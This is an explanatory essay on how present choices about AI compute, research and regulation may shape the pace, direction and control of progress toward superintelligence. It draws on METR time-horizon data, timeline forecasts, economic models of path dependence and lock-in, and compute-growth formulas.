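# How present-day AI investment, research and regulation choices shape the path toward superintelligence

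## What is the claim, and where does AI development stand?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. As of December 2026, nobody has built it. The leading AI companies aim to build AI that can do anything a human can do, and some researchers expect superintelligence to follow soon after. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites the board game Go, in which programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

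Many researchers, company leaders and officials argue that today's decisions about AI funding, research and law will determine how fast superintelligence arrives, what kind of system it is and who controls it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in November that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices" of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice", with odds of disaster that nobody can change. For example, whether a criminal can use a model for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developers install. The risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

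Amodei has a stake in this claim, which is part of his stated reason for founding a company that builds the technology. But people with much darker expectations hold it too. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and they still think a sufficiently aggressive policy response can prevent it.

### The argument

Written out as premises, the argument runs:

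1. Several paths to superintelligence are open, and they lead to different outcomes.
2. Choices that people make now select among those paths.
3. Reversing the selection later costs much more than choosing differently now.
4. People can foresee the effects of a choice well enough to act on them.

Amodei's examples mostly support the premise that choices select among paths. That premise alone does not make present choices special, because there is little reason to hurry if a bad decision in 2026 is easy to undo in 2028. Path dependence therefore matters too, meaning that where a process ends up depends on early events and not only on underlying costs and preferences. The premise about foresight is easy to overlook, but the argument gives no guidance without it, because a choice could be momentous and permanent while nobody could tell which option was better.

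Technological determinists deny that several paths are open. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes the strong form of determinism as the view that technology develops by its own internal logic and dictates how society changes. Jedlička rejects this view and borrows an image from Roland's book *War and Technology*: an invention opens a door, and people decide whether to walk through. The image fits AI imperfectly, since several companies are racing to develop it and one company's restraint does not stop the others.

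A choice can change the pace of AI development, its direction, or who ends up in control, and it can change one without changing the others. If a company moves half its chips from training new models to serving customers, its next model is the same but arrives later. If the company trains the model in a way that keeps its written reasoning readable, the model may arrive on the same day as before, and its makers can inspect it more easily. If the company guards the model's files badly and a foreign government copies them, that government also controls the system, though the system and its arrival date are unchanged.

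People often confuse the pace of AI development with its direction, especially when they discuss pacing. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the capabilities of frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) advance, without stopping AI development. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spend the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. A government could impose that delay and slow the pace without getting the alignment work, which is the only part of the proposal that changes the direction.

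Three groups make the decisions at issue. Investors and companies decide how much compute to buy. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test or run AI, counted in chips or in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Companies also decide how to divide it between research and serving customers, when to release a model, and how well to protect the model from theft.

Researchers and their funders decide which problems and methods get attention. Some of their work produces algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same capability with less compute. Other work makes systems safer or easier to inspect. Both kinds of work compete for the same people and chips.

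Governments write rules for developers, control chip exports, approve data centers and power plants, and pay for research and their own AI testing. The American think tank IFP illustrates the range in its 23 recommendations on automated AI research. It wants Congress to give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, and two federal research funders to start programs on AI verification. It also calls for tighter chip export controls and joint guidelines with China.

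The groups also limit one another. Amodei noted in September that some kinds of coordination among AI companies are legally difficult and need government support, so whether rival companies can slow down together depends partly on the government.

### What AI can do in December 2026

A common yardstick is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of largely software tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve in which the probability of success falls as tasks get longer:

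$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a task takes a person, $\beta$ sets how steeply the probability of success $p$ falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the horizon, the task length at which $p$ equals one half. The hours therefore measure difficulty. A model with a horizon of 27 hours may finish a 27-hour task much faster than a person would, but it fails about half the tasks of that length.

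*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year, whereas IFP worked with a doubling time of roughly seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year.

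The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times, even one no larger than the usual variation between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The difficulty of a tenfold increase in the horizon also depends on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

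Benchmark tasks may also be a poor guide to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at an 80% success rate, extrapolated from benchmarks, with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal AI use. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, real work would trail the benchmarks by about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's rate. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations from June to October. If that continues, progress on real work will be slower than the benchmarks suggest, as well as delayed.

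The most important ability for the argument about present choices is AI research. In automated AI research, AI systems design, run and interpret AI experiments. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each generation of AI builds a better one. Amodei wrote in September that this was starting to happen across the industry.

The closest outside look at how far it has gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most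 informative. IFP adds that the research group Epoch AI, which runs its own benchmarks, had seen no recent speedup in AI capabilities as of August, though METR's assessment is more recent.

Anthropic's own statements are consistent with METR's estimate. In its filing to sell shares to the public, the company said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

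AI has taken over some parts of research much more fully than others. In one Anthropic experiment that IFP describes, models and two human researchers each had five to seven days to propose and test ideas on an open AI safety problem with a score to improve. The models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which requires judging what is worth measuring, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models' lack of this judgment, which researchers call research taste, is one of the main remaining obstacles to full automation. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028.

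Even full automation would not guarantee a runaway loop. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages: better models supply more research labor, more labor raises the total research effort, and more effort yields better models. The middle stage could stall if experiments need more compute than a company has. Davidson thinks Anthropic's speedup rules out the strongest versions of this objection, because the company roughly doubled its pace without hitting that limit. He also thinks compute could still become the bottleneck later.

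### How soon superintelligence might arrive

Some well-informed forecasters now think superintelligence could arrive very soon. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there is maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year "if we do not slow" (*Paul Christiano*, 2026).

Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project, all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They roughly define this as AI so good that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best human team without any AI. Their main model gives a median of February 2027 when they assume that AI currently multiplies the pace of progress by 1.7, which is their reading of METR's estimate. Their simpler extrapolations give dates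 from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

In August the most bullish member of the team, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%. METR's report changed the team's forecasts more than anything else did, so those forecasts depend heavily on non-public evidence.

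*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives much later dates. In April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with outstanding prediction records.

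This milestone is broader than automating AI research, but that explains only part of the difference, because the AI Futures Project gives a similarly broad white-collar milestone a substantial chance of arriving before 2028. The panel also answered months before METR's report came out. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but it is weaker evidence about how long the last and hardest occupations will take. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026) allows for both early and late arrival, with a 25% chance by 2027 of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

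Both short forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so the forecasters accept that a choice could change its pace.

All four of the argument's premises could hold even if superintelligence is decades away. A training method that became standard in 2027 might still shape a system that arrives in 2050. A shorter timeline leaves less time to correct mistakes. If superintelligence is a year away, people have to notice and reverse a bad decision within months, and Christiano expects reversal to become harder as the systems improve. A company that withholds a very powerful model for safety reasons may find that the model, or the technique for making it, has leaked.

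If the short forecasts are right, there are also fewer choices that can matter. A law that takes effect in 2029 cannot shape a system that arrives in 2027, and neither can a doctoral program that admits its first students next autumn. If the panel's dates are right, both have time to work, but their designers must foresee effects more than twenty years ahead. Acting too early can also waste effort. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers that concern them now.

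## When do early choices fix a technology's later course?

Many choices are easy to undo, so there is little need to act on them early. A firm that buys the wrong accounting software can usually replace it a year later for about the same price. In the early 1980s economists began to work out why some choices are much harder to reverse. Their examples come mostly from typewriters, cars, video recorders and nuclear reactors.

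The best-known case of path dependence is the keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) uses it to illustrate how even chance events in the distant past can shape an outcome. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867, but its typebars jammed when the typist struck them in quick succession. He spent six years improving the machine, partly by rearranging the letters to reduce jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, and its mechanics finished the QWERTY layout.

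QWERTY's early lead was tiny. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and the layout served no mechanical purpose on rival machines without typebars. Some of these rivals came with the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet the American typewriter industry settled on QWERTY in the mid-1890s, just as the mechanical reason for it was disappearing.

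David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and used Remington's QWERTY layout from the start. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, learning the layout became more useful to typists, which in turn made the machines more useful to offices. Retraining typists was expensive and changing a machine's keys had become cheap, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew.

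### What makes a choice reinforce itself

Economists call this kind of feedback increasing returns: an option becomes more attractive the more people have already adopted it. It can end in lock-in, a point after which far fewer outcomes remain likely than before. (Some philosophers also use the word for values that might persist for very long periods.)

The simplest source of increasing returns is scale. A $1 million factory adds $1,000 to the cost of each machine if it makes 1,000 of them, but only $10 if it makes 100,000. Learning by doing also improves the product. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once engineers had experience with real ones in flight.

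A product has network effects when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The economic-history encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of track gauge: a railway benefits more from a gauge when more of its connecting railways share it. Compatibility also matters in research, where an idea may win because it suits existing chips. Computer scientists call this the hardware lottery.

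Textbooks tell people to ignore sunk costs, the money or effort that nobody can get back, when deciding what to do next. Even a firm that follows this advice will keep an old machine for as long as running it costs less than buying and running a new one. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, dislikes the term "sunk costs" for a related reason. Skills and relationships that people built around an earlier choice go on producing benefits, so people gain by switching only if the alternative offers greater benefits.

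Adaptive expectations can decide a contest between standards almost by themselves. If buyers believe one standard will win, they choose it to avoid being stuck with the loser, and their purchases make it win.

Institutions can also last because people build careers and businesses around a law or an agency and then have a reason to protect it. Officials can use their authority to rewrite the rules and give themselves more power. Politicians who expect their opponents to govern next sometimes deliberately make a policy hard to repeal, even though this limits their own options too. None of this guarantees survival. Pierson cites the political scientist Theda Skocpol's list of very large American voluntary associations, most of which had at some point enrolled over 1% of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, ten were still above that threshold a century or more after their founding.

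Feedback can also discourage adoption. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads, because good dam sites run out. Arthur expected technologies like this to share a market instead of taking it over.

### Arthur's model in numbers

Arthur's model, which reached most economists through *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), has two new technologies, A and B, that compete to replace an obsolete one. People arrive one at a time, and each person chooses once and keeps the choice. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose they value the technologies as follows, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of earlier adopters:

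| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| A-lovers | $10+0.1n_A$ | $8+0.1n_B$ |
| B-lovers | $8+0.1n_A$ | $10+0.1n_B$ |

A B-lover switches to A when

$$8+0.1n_A>10+0.1n_B,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad n_A-n_B>20.$$

At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead over B goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads minus tails. Eventually one technology gets 21 ahead, which takes 441 arrivals on average with these numbers. If that technology is A, the B-lovers start choosing A too, so its lead keeps growing and nobody chooses B again.

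Nobody can predict the winner from tastes and technical quality, because the model treats A and B exactly alike. But someone who keeps count can see the odds moving. If A leads by $d$, and neither side has yet reached 21, the chance that A wins is

$$\frac{21+d}{42}.$$

If the first adopter chooses A, A's chance rises from 50% to 52%. A lead of ten adopters, which a single government order might produce, raises it to 74%.

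Without the bonus of 0.1 per earlier adopter, returns are constant and there is no lock-in. Everyone chooses the technology they prefer, and the market approaches an even split. After 10,000 arrivals the gap is typically about 100 people, which puts A's share within half a percentage point of 50%. An early lead of 21 locks in A under increasing returns, but here it adds only a tenth of a percentage point to A's share. Lock-in also fails if the bonus stops growing too soon. A bonus capped at 1.5 could never outweigh a difference in taste worth 2, so both technologies would survive.

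Reversal becomes steadily more expensive as A's lead grows. A subsidy of just over 0.1 will bring the next B-lover back to B when A leads by 21, but it takes more than 98 when A leads by 1,000. Arthur concluded that small taxes and subsidies cannot shift a market after lock-in. It is also hard for a government to keep two such technologies in balance, because a small subsidy to the loser achieves nothing and a large one can tip the whole market the other way.

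The better technology can also lose. Suppose everyone values technology A at 10 plus 0.1 for each of its existing users, and B at 8 plus 0.3 for each of its existing users. The first person picks A, which makes A more attractive to the next, so everyone else picks A too and B never gets a user. Once A has 100 users, the next person gets a value of 20 from it, but would have gotten 38 from B if those 100 people had picked B instead.

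### How submarines shaped nuclear power

Nuclear power is a larger example than the keyboard, and its early choice was deliberate. A reactor needs a coolant to remove heat and, in most designs, a moderator to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. In the 1950s engineers were also developing reactors that used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and reactors with a graphite moderator and a gas coolant. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) notes that light water dominates the market despite its reputation as an inferior technology. Cowan attributes this largely to the US Navy, which adopted light water early and worked hard to develop it for submarines.

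The Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories helped design the first submarine reactor, and Westinghouse's Bettis laboratory built it, according to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*. The submarine *Nautilus* went to sea under nuclear power in 1955. Admiral Hyman Rickover's naval program then led the construction of Shippingport, a civilian power station in Pennsylvania that opened in 1957, and commercial firms scaled up the Navy's light-water design. When American electricity companies began ordering reactors in large numbers in the 1960s, light-water reactors had years of operating experience and a group of firms that knew how to build them, while other designs had much less of both.

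The main mechanism was learning by doing, and the Navy paid for the learning. It needed compact reactors for submarines, so its choice of design was reasonable. Electricity companies then inherited that design, although compactness matters far less in a power station on land.

It is less clear that light water's dominance was a mistake, because nobody can observe what the other reactor designs would have become with equal development. Light water also had an advantage unrelated to submarines, since it needs enriched uranium and the United States already had large enrichment plants from its weapons program.

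The lock-in was also incomplete. Britain opened a gas-cooled station in 1956, a year before Shippingport. France built its own gas-cooled reactors but abandoned them for light water at the end of the 1960s. Canada stayed with heavy water and still uses it. A country willing to support its own nuclear industry could therefore keep a different design.

### Is harmful lock-in rare?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think other economists have greatly exaggerated the problem. David had cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which faster typing on the Dvorak layout, a rival to QWERTY patented in 1932, repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. But in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis reviewed the records of typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior.

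An obvious weakness of the Navy study is that Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, the Navy's chief time-and-motion expert, oversaw it and owned the patent on the layout, according to an article on the archive site Yarchive. A later study for the General Services Administration, the US government's property and purchasing agency, and more recent ergonomic research found little advantage in Dvorak's layout.

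Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, later used probability theory to test stories about QWERTY's origins and evolution, and reported strong support for David's arguments. This is useful evidence about how the layout arose, but it cannot show that another layout is faster. Digitopoly's *Vox gets QWERTY wrong* (2017) offers a more mundane reason for QWERTY's survival. It describes a typist who considered carrying a Dvorak keyboard around but gave up because each Windows machine would need new drivers. Users of a minority standard face this kind of inconvenience repeatedly, even after they have learned the new layout.

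Experiments give Liebowitz and Margolis some support. In 2009, the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested whether people in a laboratory market would stay with an inferior product, and found no cases in which they did (Jane Takes On History, *Battle of the Keys*, 2021). They concluded that the danger of getting stuck this way lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. But this kind of experiment is a better test of whether people can coordinate than of whether they will give up a skill they have used for twenty years.

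The more general objection is about what path dependence means. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separated three degrees of it, using the contest between the VHS and Beta video formats:

- First degree: the formats were equally good and VHS won by luck. The early choice lasted but did no harm.
- Second degree: Beta turned out to be better, but nobody could have known this when VHS took over. The outcome is regrettable, though nobody made an avoidable error.
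- Third degree: people had enough information to see that Beta was better and a feasible way to get it, and the market chose VHS anyway.

Liebowitz and Margolis count only avoidable errors as a challenge to standard economics, and they think such errors are hard to find. They do not count the adoption of VHS as one, because they deny that VHS was notably inferior.

Avoidable errors should be rare in markets because somebody can usually profit from preventing them. In the example where B improves faster than A, an owner of B could launch it by paying the first seven users a total of just over 7.7, then recover the money from the many later users. If the owner waited until A had 100 users, they would have to pay forty people a total of about 246. This solution is impossible in Arthur's model, which assumes that nobody owns or sets a price for either technology. Foresight alone may not help,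 since Arthur found that rational expectations about what later adopters will choose can make lock-in worse.

Liebowitz and Margolis also make it very hard for an error to count as avoidable. If the only obstacle to a better standard is the cost of getting millions of people to switch together, they treat that cost like any other and conclude that the switch is not worth making. By that reasoning, almost any bad standard that survives counts as efficient.

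Pierson accepts that investors can correct some errors, but sees two large limits on this. First, the benefits of a good choice often go to people outside the firm that makes it, as when companies cluster in one region and share its suppliers and skilled workers, so no investor can collect enough of the gain to pay for the switch. The second and larger limit is in politics, where nobody can patent a good law or raise venture capital for one. A politician who faces an election in two years also has little reason to act now for benefits that arrive in twenty. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to spend political capital on Social Security's long-term finances because they were "some other guy's problem".

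Pierson also thinks that unforeseeable errors deserve study, since historians want to know why a society took one course and not another. But the premise about foresight requires errors that people can recognize in advance and feasibly avoid, which Liebowitz and Margolis consider rare. Their reasons for optimism apply to some AI decisions more than others. A company that buys the wrong chips bears most of the loss, so it has a strong reason to choose well, but if it trains a dangerous model, other people may bear most of the loss.

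### Critical junctures

A critical juncture is a relatively short period when several outcomes are possible, after which it is hard to go back. The political scientists Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan traced Europe's party systems to a few such periods, when conflicts divided voters. Parties formed around the divisions and survived for generations.

Pierson warns against treating the juncture as the whole explanation. Unless some mechanism keeps reproducing the result after the original event is over, even an upheaval will leave little trace. A minor event can also have large effects if it comes early enough. In Arthur's model, the juncture is the period before either technology gets 21 adopters ahead, and it can end with something as ordinary as one more person choosing A.

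A juncture is difficult to recognize while it is happening. An observer of the model can calculate how close the market is to lock-in only because the size of the bonus and the strength of people's tastes are known. Nobody has those numbers for a real technology. People who want urgent action also have a motive to call the present a juncture, so that claim needs evidence about the feedback that would cause lock-in.

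A government order can sometimes undo lock-in. Britain enacted a shift to the metric system, which buyers and sellers could hardly have managed on their own. Pierson considers this a modest example, because switching costs were relatively low and the main problem was getting everyone to move at the same time. An order solves that problem, but it does not make replacing factories or retraining a workforce cheap.

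### A four-part test

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about any choice that supposedly sets a technology's course.

1. Was there a real alternative? Someone must have been able to choose differently, and the other option must have led somewhere else. If a rival would have made the same choice a few months later, the decision changed little beyond the date.
2. What feedback reinforces the choice? It should be possible to name the mechanism and say whether it is still growing. Without one, later decisions will probably dilute the effect, as they do under constant returns.
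3. What would reversal cost? The answer should include recurring costs as well as the one-time expense of switching, and how quickly both are rising. It also matters who would have to pay, since a switch that benefits everyone may still have no sponsor.
4. Could people have foreseen the effect well enough to tell which option was better?

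## How far do money and computing power set the pace?

More spending on compute may not bring superintelligence sooner, because several steps lie between the money and a more capable model, and any of them can become a bottleneck. Compute spending is still the easiest AI decision to measure, and in many forecasts it determines when superintelligence arrives.

In *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, investment pays for chips, the factories that make them, the data centers that house them, and research into better hardware and software. This spending increases effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it. As effective compute grows, AI can do more kinds of work, the economy grows, and part of that growth pays for more chips.

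For now, there is enough money to keep expanding computing power. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the largest cloud companies' capital spending will reach nearly $700 billion in 2026, though some of that goes on leases and power contracts. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, even though more of the money is now borrowed.

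High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, limited AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The processors themselves were not scarce, but even a buyer with unlimited cash would have had to wait for the memory and packaging plants.

The leading AI companies then have to get hold of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute together had less than half the world's supply at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, up from 400,000 a year earlier and 100,000 the year before that.

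Serving customers takes a large part of AI companies' computing power. The pace depends most on research compute, the part a company uses for training, experiments and AI research agents. The two uses compete directly. Axios reports that Anthropic schedules training around customers' peak hours to save money. Researchers run experiments to find out which ideas work, and these can take far more compute than the final training run.

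### Why capability might track compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned the last part of this chain into a formula. Let $Y$ be the time horizon, $C$ training compute and $X$ experiment compute. Let $A$ be the efficiency of the algorithms, so that doubling $A$ makes each FLOP of training worth two. The horizon depends on effective training compute, $AC$. Writing $g$ for a growth rate,

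$$g_Y=\gamma\,(g_C+g_A),$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more effective compute.

Algorithms improve because companies run experiments:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=k\,A^{1-b}X^{e},\quad\text{so}\quad g_A=k\,\frac{X^{e}}{A^{b}}.$$

The exponent $e$ sets how much extra experiments help, and $b$ sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose experiment compute grows at a steady rate. If algorithms lag behind, the fraction rises and algorithmic progress speeds up. If they get ahead, it slows down. Progress therefore settles at the rate where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which is $g_A=(e/b)\,g_X$. When training and experiment compute both grow at the rate $g$, the result is

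$$g_Y=\gamma\left(1+\frac{e}{b}\right)g.$$

Everything in front of $g$ is constant, so the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling, its growth rate halves and the horizon takes twice as long to double.

Plausible values fit the older trend quite well. Whitfill and colleagues put $\gamma$ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for $e/b$ at OpenAI. With those values, the horizon lengthens about 3.4-fold a year if compute grows fourfold a year. The seven-month doubling that METR (2026) found for 2019 to 2025 is equivalent to about 3.3-fold a year.

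The proportionality holds only if $\gamma$ stays the same as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model families. The models in each family differ in size but share practically the same training methods, so $A$ is fixed and only compute varies. If $\gamma$ is constant, the horizon should rise with compute in a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after each combination of family and benchmark was given its own starting level (an R-squared of 0.906). Correcting for an inefficient balance of model size and training data raised this to 94.9%.

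The line fits the data well, but this is only a modest test. Whitfill and colleagues inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattens somewhat among the largest models. They do not consider the evidence decisive.

Their forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, under which the company's compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes one-month tasks half the time then arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them must happen during the slowdown. If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays are longer. For example, AI that completes one-week tasks half the time is delayed by seven years instead of two.

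All these dates assume a seven-month doubling, and events have overtaken them. At that rate, a horizon of one hour in March 2025 would have reached 27 hours in about December 2027. Public models got there by November 2026, although on a new set of tasks. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues now report, going from 27 hours to a work month of 167 hours takes

$$3.6\times\log_2\frac{167}{27}\approx 9.5\text{ months}.$$

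If compute growth were halved, the milestone would take about 19 months from November 2026, moving it from around September 2027 to June 2028. For a milestone this close, even such a drastic slowdown would delay it by less than a year.

The formula can also be used to distinguish a temporary setback from a lasting one. If a company's compute normally quadruples every year and it loses three quarters of its chips, it eventually ends up about a year behind, then grows as before. In Arthur's model, this is a delay rather than lock-in, because nothing amplifies the loss.

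### What a tenfold cut would do

The AI Futures Project adapted its forecasting model to estimate how much a company would slow down if it lost 90% of its research compute and could not replace it. The median estimate was a slowdown of about sixfold, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8, relative to a company whose chips and staff stayed at their old level. The company would fall behind faster against a rival whose compute kept growing.

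The sixfold figure may seem odd, since one might expect either a tenfold slowdown or a much smaller one. The cut slows future training, but the company keeps the model it has already trained and can go on improving it. Let $K$ be the effective compute accumulated in that model, $T$ the FLOP of training the company can do in a year, and $S$ the efficiency of its software. Then

$$\frac{dK}{dt}=TS,\quad\text{and the rate of progress is}\quad g=\frac{TS}{K}.$$

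Right after the cut, $T$ is a tenth of what it was, so progress slows tenfold. The pace then partly recovers because software keeps improving and each remaining FLOP achieves more, until capability is growing at the same rate as software.

Let $N$ be the slowdown once things have settled, comparing the two companies at the same capability $K$. Since $K=TS/g$ for both,

$$\frac{TS}{g}=\frac{(T/10)\,S_{\text{cut}}}{g/N},\quad\text{which gives}\quad \frac{S_{\text{cut}}}{S}=\frac{10}{N}.$$

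With a sixfold slowdown, the company with fewer chips needs software about 1.7 times as efficient to reach the same capability.

It also finds software improvements more slowly. A tenth of the compute reduces its research effort by a factor of $10^{e}$. Because its software is already further along, the next improvement is harder to find by a factor of $(10/N)^{b}$. Since capability and software now grow at the same rate, the product of these factors is the slowdown itself:

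$$N=10^{e}\left(\frac{10}{N}\right)^{b},\quad\text{so}\quad N=10^{(e+b)/(1+b)}.$$

The results are sensible at both extremes. If ideas never get harder to find, $b=0$ and the slowdown $N$ is $10^{e}$, or about 3.2 when $e=0.5$, which reflects only the loss of research effort. If ideas get harder to find very quickly, $b$ is large and $N$ approaches 10, because software can hardly make up for the missing training. With $e=0.5$ and $b=1.25$, $N$ is almost exactly six.

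These numbers are rough estimates. The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of experiment compute partly by polling AI researchers, and most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress, which nobody knows precisely. The model also treats training as one continuous run. A real company sometimes has to start a new model from scratch, which would take far longer on a tenth of the chips, so six may be too low. For a cut about two years before AI can automate coding, the median is closer to five.

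Compute strongly influences pace in both models. But a tenfold cut is far more severe than anything investors would do voluntarily. Both models also assume that research is limited by experiments, not by the people or AI agents who design them, and that assumption needs testing.

### Capability sped up when chip sales slowed

Recent history seems at first to contradict the proportional model. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which halves the growth rate on a logarithmic scale. Under that model, the time horizon's doubling time should have risen from seven months to 14, but it is now 3.6 months.

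Growth in time horizons sped up, and so did growth in the best score on the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That score began rising 90% faster in April 2024.

Chip sales are a poor measure of research compute, however. Many of the world's AI chips are used to select advertisements and social media posts, or to run models from smaller developers. While growth in sales slowed, the leading companies took a larger share of the total. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

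Because of this, the model no longer predicts a slowdown, but it still does not explain the speedup. If compute growth of fourfold a year went with a doubling every seven months, a doubling every 3.6 months would require compute to grow about 15-fold a year. Anthropic came closest to that rate in 2026. By Epoch AI's figures, its compute spending rose from around $3 billion in the first quarter to nearly $10 billion in the third, which would be an elevenfold annual rate if it lasted. Much of that compute must have gone to serving customers, since the company's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter.

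Companies also changed how they used their compute. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and the training process rewards successful attempts. Epoch AI found the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so part of the speedup may come from companies improving what is easiest to score. Reinforcement learning also started from a small share of training budgets, and a company can increase a small share much faster than its total compute. Once the share is large, growth should slow toward the pace of total compute.

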